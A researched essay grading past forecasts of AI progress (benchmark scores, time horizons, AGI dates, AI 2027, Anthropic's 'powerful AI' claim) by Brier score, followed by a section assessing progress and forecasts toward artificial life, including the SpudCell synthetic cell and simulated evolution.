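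Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for helping to create biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. By that count, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% on all three.

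That result depends on who marks the questions. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and the following month Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the weapons question as ambiguous. Leaving it out improves the average to 0.14. There were only three questions, so one disputed ruling can change the average from respectable to poor.

### What broader panels expected

Forecasters who weren't AI enthusiasts have done much worse at predicting benchmark scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model reached about 50%.

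The largest graded set from a mixed panel comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats made predictions in 2022. So far 38 of its 172 questions have come due. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the progress AI actually made:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
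|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts gave it 8.6% and did only slightly better, scoring 0.84.

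The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. So their errors on AI seem to come from something about AI, or about what they knew of it, rather than from a general habit of underestimating technological progress.

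Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither did better than two very crude methods, assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, so the crude methods did better than they would on questions about AI alone. Still, a forecaster should have a good reason for predicting a departure from a trend.

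LEAP, the same institute's newer panel, has fewer results so far, but they are similar. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% during 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

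The panel expected this much progress to take five years, and it took a few weeks. The panel was clearly too pessimistic, but the result is weaker evidence of a sudden leap than the percentages suggest because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. When LEAP asked the question, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five, two more than the earlier models combined.

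In spring 2026 LEAP's members forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. As Forecasting Research Institute reports, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had even closed. (Naam puts it at four hours, which would beat all three medians.)

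AI has also come close to beating superforecasters at forecasting sooner than predicted. ForecastBench compares AI systems' predictions with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In LEAP's survey, the superforecasters' median date for AI to beat them was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which usually need more judgement than questions about data.

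AI has drawn level but hasn't won, so strictly speaking the forecasts can't be settled yet. The test may also overstate AI's ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of the superforecasters who gave early dates thought that passing the test wouldn't mean much. AI systems now answer different questions from the ones people answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Developers can also enter repeatedly until a system scores well by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts age. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

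Trying to write questions that anyone can mark can also make them confusing, as happened with the institute's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, described earlier. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends asking directly how likely each kind of progress is and adding separate questions that can be scored. That seems better, because someone who predicts AI progress correctly can still be wrong about how a panel will judge it.

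### Too sure in both directions

A median forecast can be close to the truth even if most of the forecasters are far too confident. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini tested for this overconfidence without waiting for the outcomes. He asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, including what share of contestants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming competition. For each question, they had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

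If people were well calibrated, about nine in ten of their ranges would contain the answer. But on the programming question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half of them will miss, whatever the answer turns out to be. Respondents could have avoided this by giving wider ranges, even 0% to 100%. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it was a fad.

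This is a reason to be suspicious of a single forecaster's narrow range of dates for AGI, whether the dates are early or late. Ann, one of the two invented forecasters at the start, gave a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and a 95% chance by the end of 2035. Carlini's readers behaved much more like Ann than like Bob, the other invented forecaster.

### The people who say it in public

Published predictions usually come without a probability, so one can only count hits, not calculate a Brier score. The State of AI Report (2026), Nathan Benaich's annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its own forecasts since 2018. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

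Neither figure is very informative by itself, because anyone could score 95% by predicting near-certain events. Benaich's team tries to predict unusual ones, such as a particular takeover or an AI system beating a benchmark. The team also grades its own forecasts, which matters most for the partial hits. In the latest batch of ten, two were hits and five were partial hits.

The team's explanation of its misses is more useful than the total, because it found that they were usually about when something would happen, not whether it would. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That had not happened a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Such an error is forgivable for most purposes, but a prediction that something will happen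 by the end of 2029 is wrong if it happens three years later.

Most of these predictions name an event and a deadline, but "AGI 2027" on Benaich's latest list is undefined. In a year, he could defend marking it a hit, a miss or a partial hit.

Taylor's collection is less systematic, but it covers much bolder claims. She graded a dozen predictions about 2025 by various people. One was correct and one was partly correct. Of the ten failures, nine overestimated AI and one, her own, underestimated it. The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, who said that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

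One of the failed predictions came from Elon Musk, who said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor marks this as mostly false, because AI was already better than people at some things and hopeless at others. In 2025 Musk said digital superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", which means by the end of December 2026. Taken literally, "for sure" is a probability of 100%, so if he is wrong again he will receive the maximum Brier penalty of 1.

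Like Musk, the programmer Victor Taelin has postponed his prediction by a year. He offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could, by the end of 2025. When it didn't, he predicted that AGI would more likely than not arrive in 2026.

Dario Amodei's best-known missed prediction, made in March 2025, was that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. By September 2025 AI wasn't writing 90% of code, though Redwood Research thought it was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed. The software company studied by He et al. labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026, so for at least that firm Amodei's prediction was only about seven months too early.

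He was more seriously wrong about how much the figure would matter, or at least encouraged others to be wrong about it. Anthropic's employees said in autumn 2025 that Claude was making them only 20% to 40% more productive. The main estimate in He et al. was that AI had raised output at the software company by 46%. So although his prediction came nearly true, it misled anyone who took it to mean that programmers would soon have nothing to do.

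### Anthropic's date for a country of geniuses

Anthropic has made a much larger prediction, which can soon be checked. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Its description of such AI included intellectual abilities that match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines.

To make this testable, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said such a system should be able to automate virtually all AI research, automate the remote part of scientific research at most companies and laboratories, and do the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he says, the prediction has failed. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

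Anthropic gave no probability, but "we expect" suggests something like 50%. On that reading, its Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.25 whether or not the prediction comes true. Greenblatt's would be 0.0036 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true.

He also worked out what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, engineers at AI companies would be working about five times faster, and AI would usually succeed at randomly chosen engineering tasks that take a decent engineer many months. By December, AI would have automated virtually all research engineering.

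Anthropic's employees now report an uplift well above five in emoji polls, though such polls may not be reliable. But nothing published suggests that AI can usually finish a randomly chosen task of many months, and McCandlish says it still can't make the most important contributions to training models by itself. The prediction will probably fail, though a 6% chance looks less like an overestimate than it did.

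Greenblatt himself underestimated AI progress in at least one respect. In late 2025 he extended METR's trend and projected time horizons of 16 hours at a 50% success rate and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview roughly matched both in METR's May results, more than seven months early. He could still be right that Anthropic's date was too soon.

### A scenario that fell behind and then caught up

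*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numerical predictions. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category first because it didn't think computing power should dominate the result. That choice is reasonable, and it probably wasn't self-serving, since it made the group's own forecasts look worse.

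The largest error was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The time horizon grew either on schedule or a third too slowly, because the group's original graph contained an error and didn't match its model. The group had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now thought the lead was two months at most.

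The scenario's most important prediction is how much AI speeds up AI research, and in early 2026 this was one of the predictions furthest behind. After METR published its November report, Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was making research progress 1.7 times as fast, which they think is five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who had used the 65% figure to stretch the rest of the timetable by half would have expected this speedup much too late.

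The group's newer computer model also gave so large an acceleration by November a low probability, less than 4% even in its most aggressive version. If the 1.7 figure is right, a forecast of 4% gets a penalty of 0.92, about as bad as the penalty for the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast on the Olympiad.

But nobody can score this forecast yet, because 1.7 is itself an estimate. If the overall acceleration was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI alone would account for a factor of only about 1.24, and the model might not have missed by much. The large apparent miss could therefore come from an error in either the forecast or the measurement. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because they believed METR.

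### Do panels guess low and famous people guess high?

There is fairly good evidence that broad panels underestimate how well AI will do on tests, since Steinhardt's forecasters, the tournament's participants and LEAP's experts all did so. The evidence that prominent individuals overestimate what AI will do in the world is weaker.

AI Digest's respondents don't fit this pattern, though. Their benchmark forecasts were close overall, but they overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, as Kokotajlo's group did. Individuals can also be too optimistic about tests. One person in Taylor's collection expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and the best model got 37.2%. So the difference probably depends less on whether a panel or a person made the forecast than on how much the forecasters already expected of AI.

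Revenue is an exception to the second half. It is a real-world effect, but AI Digest's respondents underestimated it by nearly half. The real-world predictions that keep failing are about AI replacing people. In 2025 one popular account on X predicted that with six more months of improvement, Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs. It didn't come close. People can pay for AI long before it can do anyone's whole job, so revenue can boom without many white-collar workers losing their jobs.

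Individuals who make modest, specific predictions sometimes do well. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview support his prediction at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%.

### Who gets remembered, and for what

Bold predictions also attract more attention than dull ones. Suppose 1,000 people guess when AI will pass some test, and their guesses scatter evenly around the right answer. If journalists quote only the ten earliest, readers will see only predictions that were much too early and may wrongly conclude that everyone is overexcited. Taylor warns that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress, and she describes her collection as a convenience sample.

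Selection can also exaggerate the opposite error. Researchers tend to create a benchmark when AI is bad at something and lose interest once AI has mastered it, so forecasters are often asked about tests on which scores are about to rise. Summaries are also more likely to include questions that produced huge surprises. AI Digest avoided some of this by choosing its questions before the year began and reporting on all of them, so its results deserve more weight than any list of famous mistakes.

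Many of the surprises also have the same cause. When AI companies learned to train reasoning models, scores went up in mathematics, programming and science at about the same time. A forecaster who didn't see that coming would have been wrong about all of them, but would really have made one mistake. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that a set of related ones is worth:

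*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the correlation between the errors on any two of them. If *r* were 0.5, AI Digest's five benchmark questions would count as about 1.7 independent questions, and the four AI results in the tournament would count as 1.6. Nobody has measured *r* for these questions, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together.

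The measurements overlap too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became a study of why that was difficult. It found that the repeated observations came mostly from a few sources, that new versions of a benchmark didn't always keep the same scale, and that testing methods changed. Two forecasters who both use METR's horizons and Epoch's index can easily agree because they are using the same data.

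### From one year to three

A forecaster who was right about 2025 might seem like a good person to ask about 2029. There isn't much evidence for this. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. (The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.)

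Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about whether high scores lead to AGI. A year of accurate predictions about SWE-bench can't settle that disagreement, because both would have made the same predictions.

Errors also compound over time. AI Digest's respondents typically expected revenue to triple at most, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even with the right starting point they would have been wrong by a factor of 1.6 after one year. If that gap recurred each year for three years, they would be wrong by a factor of about four. A longer period also gives more time for something like o3 to appear, or for a shortage of money to end a trend that had looked dependable. And if AI now speeds up its own development, as METR thinks, the coming years may differ from those in which forecasters earned their reputations.

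Short-range results are still useful for identifying forecasters who should have known better. If a panel's median forecast for a date four years away comes true within weeks, its members probably need to rethink the later dates they gave for harder things. They shouldn't move every date by the same proportion, because the panel may have been wrong about a programming test but right about how long it takes to automate psychotherapy. If someone has predicted two years in a row that AGI would arrive the following year, his third such prediction deserves very little weight unless he can explain what he got wrong.

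A direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions fall due. The most important of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he hasn't, both groups will score almost perfectly, and the result will hardly distinguish between them. If he has, both will have been badly wrong, with a penalty of 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts.

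## The race to build artificial life

"Artificial life" covers three goals: biologists want to assemble a living cell from non-living molecules and to make an organism that runs on a genome people designed, while computer scientists want software in which digital organisms keep evolving without limit. Biologists reached the genome goal in 2010 or 2016, depending on how much of the genome has to be new. They look unlikely to build a living cell from scratch by the end of 2029, though a team in Minnesota came closer in July 2026 than anyone had before. The software goal is the hardest to forecast because nobody can say exactly what would count as success.

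### Where the finish lines are

*Open Problems in Artificial Life* (Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, 2000) lists fourteen challenges drawn up after a conference. The first is to make a very simple organism in a test tube. The organism has to live on only simple forms of energy and material from its surroundings, and it has to reproduce, evolve and die. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) has a similar but more precise criterion, a system that replicates and evolves while "fed only by small molecule nutrients". Both criteria exclude a cell that needs ready-made proteins.

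The list has no separate entry for designed genomes. Bedau and colleagues mention efforts to strip bacteria down to their essential genes, but only as work that "may point the way to a solution while not constituting one".

For software, they require an artificial chemistry, a simulation in which imaginary molecules collide and react by simple rules until living things form. Programs that copy themselves aren't enough. The simulated molecules must form the boundary between each organism and its surroundings, and their activity must maintain it. These requirements predate, and exclude, a 2024 result from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google, who let random programs rewrite each other and found that self-copying programs often appeared, although nobody had written one.

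The list doesn't define life, and its compilers admitted that they often couldn't state a challenge precisely enough to measure progress on it. Biologists still have this problem. In its paper, the Minnesota team asks "How do we know we are done?" and, as Nautilus' *Synthetic Cells to Sell Synthetic Biology* (2026) reports, answers with a judge's remark about obscenity, "I will know it when I see it". That would be a very poor way to decide whether a forecast had come true.

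### Genomes that people wrote

In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research organisation, built a complete bacterial genome of 1.08 million DNA letters from a computer file. *Creation of a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically synthesized genome* (Gibson, Glass and colleagues, 2010) describes how transplanting this genome into a bacterium of a related species produced cells controlled only by the synthetic DNA. But the recipient bacterium was already alive, and the new genome was largely a copy of a natural one.

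The institute's minimal cell of 2016 involved much more design. The researchers kept only 473 of the bacterium's 901 genes, and *Challenges in observing transcription–translation for bottom-up synthetic biology* notes that 79 of those had no assigned function. The designers knew the cell needed these genes but not why. Ten years later, 60 or 70 still have no known function, according to Hindustan Times' *Scientists take another step towards lab-made life*. This cell also began with a transplant into a living bacterium.

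AI has since designed whole genomes, though only for viruses. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University tested about 300 AI-designed genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. A virus needs a host cell's machinery to reproduce. The genome of this virus has about 5,400 letters, roughly a hundredth as many as the minimal cell's.

If the goal is only a living cell run by a synthetic genome, it has already been met. The next milestone, an AI-written genome for a whole bacterium, might arrive by 2029, because a model can learn which genes occur together without anyone knowing what they do. But the jump in length is large, and one missing essential gene is enough to kill a cell. Neither achievement would be artificial life in the sense of a system built from non-living parts.

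### The potato cell

On 1 July 2026, Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, which they built without starting from a living cell. It is a bubble of fatty membrane containing DNA and proteins. It takes in supplies by merging with smaller "feeder" bubbles, copies its DNA and divides. A protein encoded in its DNA attracts other proteins to the membrane, where they crowd together until the bubble splits.

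Earlier attempts had got stuck at division. In one that *Reconstituting alternative life using the test-bed of cell-free systems* describes, the two halves stayed joined until researchers separated them with a laser, and they divided only once. Other groups had copied DNA inside artificial cells. The physicist Tom Robinson told Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* that nobody had previously made the DNA control both growth and division. (Robinson has since joined Biotic, the nonprofit that Adamala helped found to develop the cell.)

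Here is how SpudCell compares with what the list of 2000 asked for:

| Requirement | SpudCell |
|---|---|
| Reproduces | Yes, for about five generations |
| Lives on simple energy and materials | No, it needs complex molecules made elsewhere |
| Constructs itself | It makes only some of its own proteins |
| Evolves | Faster-growing variants win, but researchers have to create the variants |

SpudCell takes about 12 hours per generation, compared with 30 minutes for the bacterium *E. coli* (Hunt, 2026, *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch*). Adamala calls it "an incredibly wimpy organism" and says it is "obviously not living". The results were released as a preprint, before peer review, but several outside experts were very impressed. John Glass, who worked on both of the Venter Institute's cells, told Quanta Magazine that combining all these functions was "a staggering technical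 accomplishment" (*For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, 2026).

A SpudCell isn't made entirely from scratch. Its ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, come from *E. coli*, although Hindustan Times says that no part of a SpudCell has ancestors. The ribosomes are non-living parts in the sense that a ribosome alone isn't alive, but only a living cell could have made them.

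The size of the genome can also be misleading, because a cell can have a very short genome if it leaves out the instructions for ribosomes and metabolism and gets their products from a laboratory. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) reports that SpudCell has 90,000 DNA letters, fewer than the 113,000 that biologists had thought might be enough for a living cell.

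### What the cell still can't do

Ribosomes are probably the hardest part. Nobody has yet made working ones from scratch, according to Science News. Each contains RNA and more than 50 proteins, which all have to fit together correctly. In bacteria, about a third of the ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes. Mistakes are especially dangerous because a faulty ribosome makes faulty proteins, some of which go into the next ribosomes.

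Natural cells use about 150 genes to make proteins. *PURE makes PURE* describes progress with a simpler kit of purified parts that reads DNA and builds proteins. To reproduce itself, the kit would have to remake all its own large molecules from a supply of small ones. Researchers have had more success remaking the kit's other proteins than its ribosomes. *Genetic encoding and expression of RNA origami cytoskeletons in synthetic cells* explores folding RNA directly into structural parts, so that fewer proteins would be needed. But according to the paper, the natural route from DNA through RNA to protein is still the only one known to support life fully.

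A cell also needs a metabolism, the chemistry that turns food into energy and building materials. SpudCell's DNA has no metabolic genes. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* describes another recent design, which combines copying DNA with making the fatty molecules of the membrane. Each function works differently once it has to share energy and materials with the others, particularly when the parts come from different organisms. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* recounts Stuart Kauffman's thought experiment of putting every living thing on Earth in a giant blender. The same molecules would remain for a while, but nothing would be alive, because life also depends on how they are organised.

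SpudCell's genome is split into seven separate rings, and after five generations only about 30% of the cells have all seven. If the rate of loss is constant, about 79% of cells with a full set pass it on intact at each division (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.3). If the rings are also lost independently, each one survives a division about 97% of the time. A single ring that was equally reliable would still be in 84% of cells after five generations, which is one reason the team wants to merge the seven.

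Lost rings may not be the main reason the cells fail. If every cell kept dividing, one cell would have 32 descendants after five generations, and about ten would have the full genome, which ought to be enough to continue the line. In Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, the bioengineer Michael Jewett suggested that the ribosomes may be spread too thin as the cells grow and split. Engelhart says the borrowed ribosomes deteriorate. Nobody knows yet which explanation is right.

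The short lineage also makes it hard for SpudCell to evolve. If one cell in a thousand has a mutation that lets it leave 10% more descendants per generation, its descendants need about 72 generations, or 36 days at SpudCell's pace, to make up half the population. The Minnesota team saw a faster-growing variant outcompete the original within five generations, but the team had engineered it.

Useful mutations have to come from copying errors, and SpudCell's copying enzyme makes too few. At one error per billion letters, a genome of 90,000 letters would change about once in 11,000 copies. But at one error per thousand letters, every copy would contain about 90 errors and the cells would soon stop working. Adamala needs an enzyme with an error rate between these two.

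### Why more computing power isn't enough

In 2000, Bedau and colleagues estimated that simulating a cell from its molecules up would take about 10¹⁵ times as much computation as the large simulations of the day. That is 50 doublings, or a century if computers double in power every two years.

In 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated the whole life cycle of a version of the minimal cell, including all 493 of its genes, according to ScienceBlog. They took a shortcut by modeling the rates of reactions instead of the motion of every atom. The simulation falls short of the challenge set in 2000, which also required the simulated cell to evolve. Such a model also depends on measurements of the real cell, which nobody can take for a cell that doesn't exist yet.

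Much of the remaining work has to happen in a laboratory, where faster computers don't speed up cell division. The necessary skills are also hard to write down. The University of Minnesota quotes Adamala as saying that collaborators had to fly in for demonstrations to get some techniques working.

AI can help more with choosing what to try. Ten ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, give nearly ten million possible recipes for a cell. A laboratory that tested 1,000 a day would need 27 years to try them all, but a model that learned from each batch might find a good one after a few thousand tests. *A framework for building a synthetic cell* (2026) proposes an automated, AI-driven laboratory for roughly this purpose, because its contributors consider combining the parts the main unsolved problem. AI is also good at designing proteins, and could perhaps design a less accurate copying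 enzyme. An automated AI researcher in 2027 would help with all of this, but it would still have to wait for the experiments.

### Forecasts for a cell from scratch

The best-known forecast has failed. In August 2007 the Associated Press (2007) reported that scientists trying to create life from scratch expected an announcement within three to ten years, or by August 2017 at the latest. The original headline, preserved on Reed College's *Publicity* page, called success in that time "likely". If "likely" means 70%, the forecast's Brier penalty is 0.49. The Venter Institute's cells don't fulfill the forecast, because they began with living bacteria. SpudCell came almost nine years after the deadline, and its inventor says it isn't alive.

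The scientists in the article did better on some details. Mark Bedau, then at a company trying to build such a cell, named a container, a genetic system and a metabolism as the three hurdles. SpudCell has the container and much of the genetic system but lacks the metabolism. Bedau also said the first artificial organisms would be so weak that keeping one alive for an hour would be a huge achievement. He was right about the weakness, though SpudCell's line lasts about 60 hours. Jack Szostak, who later supervised Adamala's doctorate, thought that evolution could simply take over once a membrane contained the right building blocks. Nobody has managed that yet.

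The 2000 list came with a hope for "significant progress" on at least its first ten challenges within a decade. That hope is too vague to grade, though nobody had made the simple organism by 2010.

Newer plans have later dates. Build-a-Cell, a global network of researchers, aims to develop living synthetic cells by 2031, according to *Build-a-Cell* (Frischmon, Sorenson and colleagues, 2021), which Adamala co-wrote. An aim isn't quite a forecast, but 2031 is a fair date to check it.

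SynCell Asia, a collaboration of laboratories across the continent, published a more detailed ten-year plan in May 2026. According to the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *Asian Scientists Unveil 10-year Roadmap to Build Synthetic Cells*, the first five years should produce a stable cell with at least 200 genes that makes its own key nutrients but still uses an external protein-making system. Cells that regenerate their own ribosomes are planned for years six to ten, or roughly 2031 to 2036. The project would be in its fourth year at the end of 2029, so it will miss the deadline even if everything goes to plan, and scientists who need funding have little reason to make their plans look slower than they are.

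A base rate also suggests a low chance. Fu, Li and Zhao (2024) write in *The Asian Synthetic Cell Initiative* that researchers have been trying to build a cell from scratch for about three decades. Laplace's rule, which earlier gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving within three years, gives a synthetic cell 9% over the same period after 30 years of failure. SpudCell raises that estimate, because it solved a problem that had held up the whole field and its makers are sharing their methods, but the need to supply ribosomes lowers it. Jewett says "we're pretty far away from something that's fully self-replicating", although the chemist Sijbren Otto told Quanta Magazine that the field was "getting quite close" to making a living thing. A cell that lives on small molecules and evolves seems to have roughly a 5% to 10% chance of being built by the end of 2029. A cell that keeps dividing as long as people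 feed it ribosomes is much more likely, and some headlines would presumably call it alive.

### The cell nobody should build

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala, Glass and Szostak, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

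The same scientists estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, so nobody can fully grade the forecast before December 2034. SpudCell doesn't contradict it, because its ribosomes came from living bacteria, and no living thing makes mirror ribosomes. If somebody learned to build ordinary ribosomes from scratch, the estimate would need to be reconsidered. If there are still no mirror bacteria in December 2034, that won't show that the estimate was right, because scientists may have heeded the warning and chosen not to make them.

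### Software that runs out of surprises

In about 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray, who later helped compile the 14 challenges, put a short self-copying program into a simulated computer called Tierra. Copying errors acted as mutations. Parasites soon evolved. These were programs too short to copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions. Other programs then evolved resistance to them.

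*Creativity in Evolution* explains why this looked promising. When organisms are part of each other's surroundings, each adaptation changes the conditions for the others, so they have to keep adapting. Tierra had this feature but still stopped producing much that was new.

Avida, a later system, rewards digital organisms for performing logical operations. In an experiment published in 2003, the most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler ones also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when they didn't. This was good evidence that evolution can build complex abilities from simpler ones. But the researchers had chosen the rewards, and organisms that have earned them all have little left to evolve towards.

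In December 2024, researchers at MIT, the Japanese company Sakana AI and elsewhere introduced the Automated Search for Artificial Life, which uses AI to look for better simulated worlds. A foundation model, a large AI model trained on very broad data, processes pictures of the worlds, and the search favours those whose appearance keeps changing in ways that are new by the model's measure. It found many interesting ones, but a world that keeps looking new by this measure over a limited run is still far from one that evolves indefinitely.

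Computing power helps more with simulated life than with cells, because a simulation can run thousands of generations in the time SpudCell takes to complete one. AI programmers can also write new worlds quickly. But if a world's rules limit how much novelty it can produce, a faster computer only reaches that limit sooner.

The lack of a test may be an even bigger obstacle. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on produces something new forever, so novelty alone can't be enough, and somebody has to judge whether the results are interesting. No finite run can prove that evolution will never stop. A forecaster could use a weaker test, such as whether important new abilities keep appearing at the same rate when the simulated world runs ten times longer, but the field hasn't agreed on one. Somebody will quite likely claim success before the end of 2029, but it is much less likely that most researchers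 in the field will agree.
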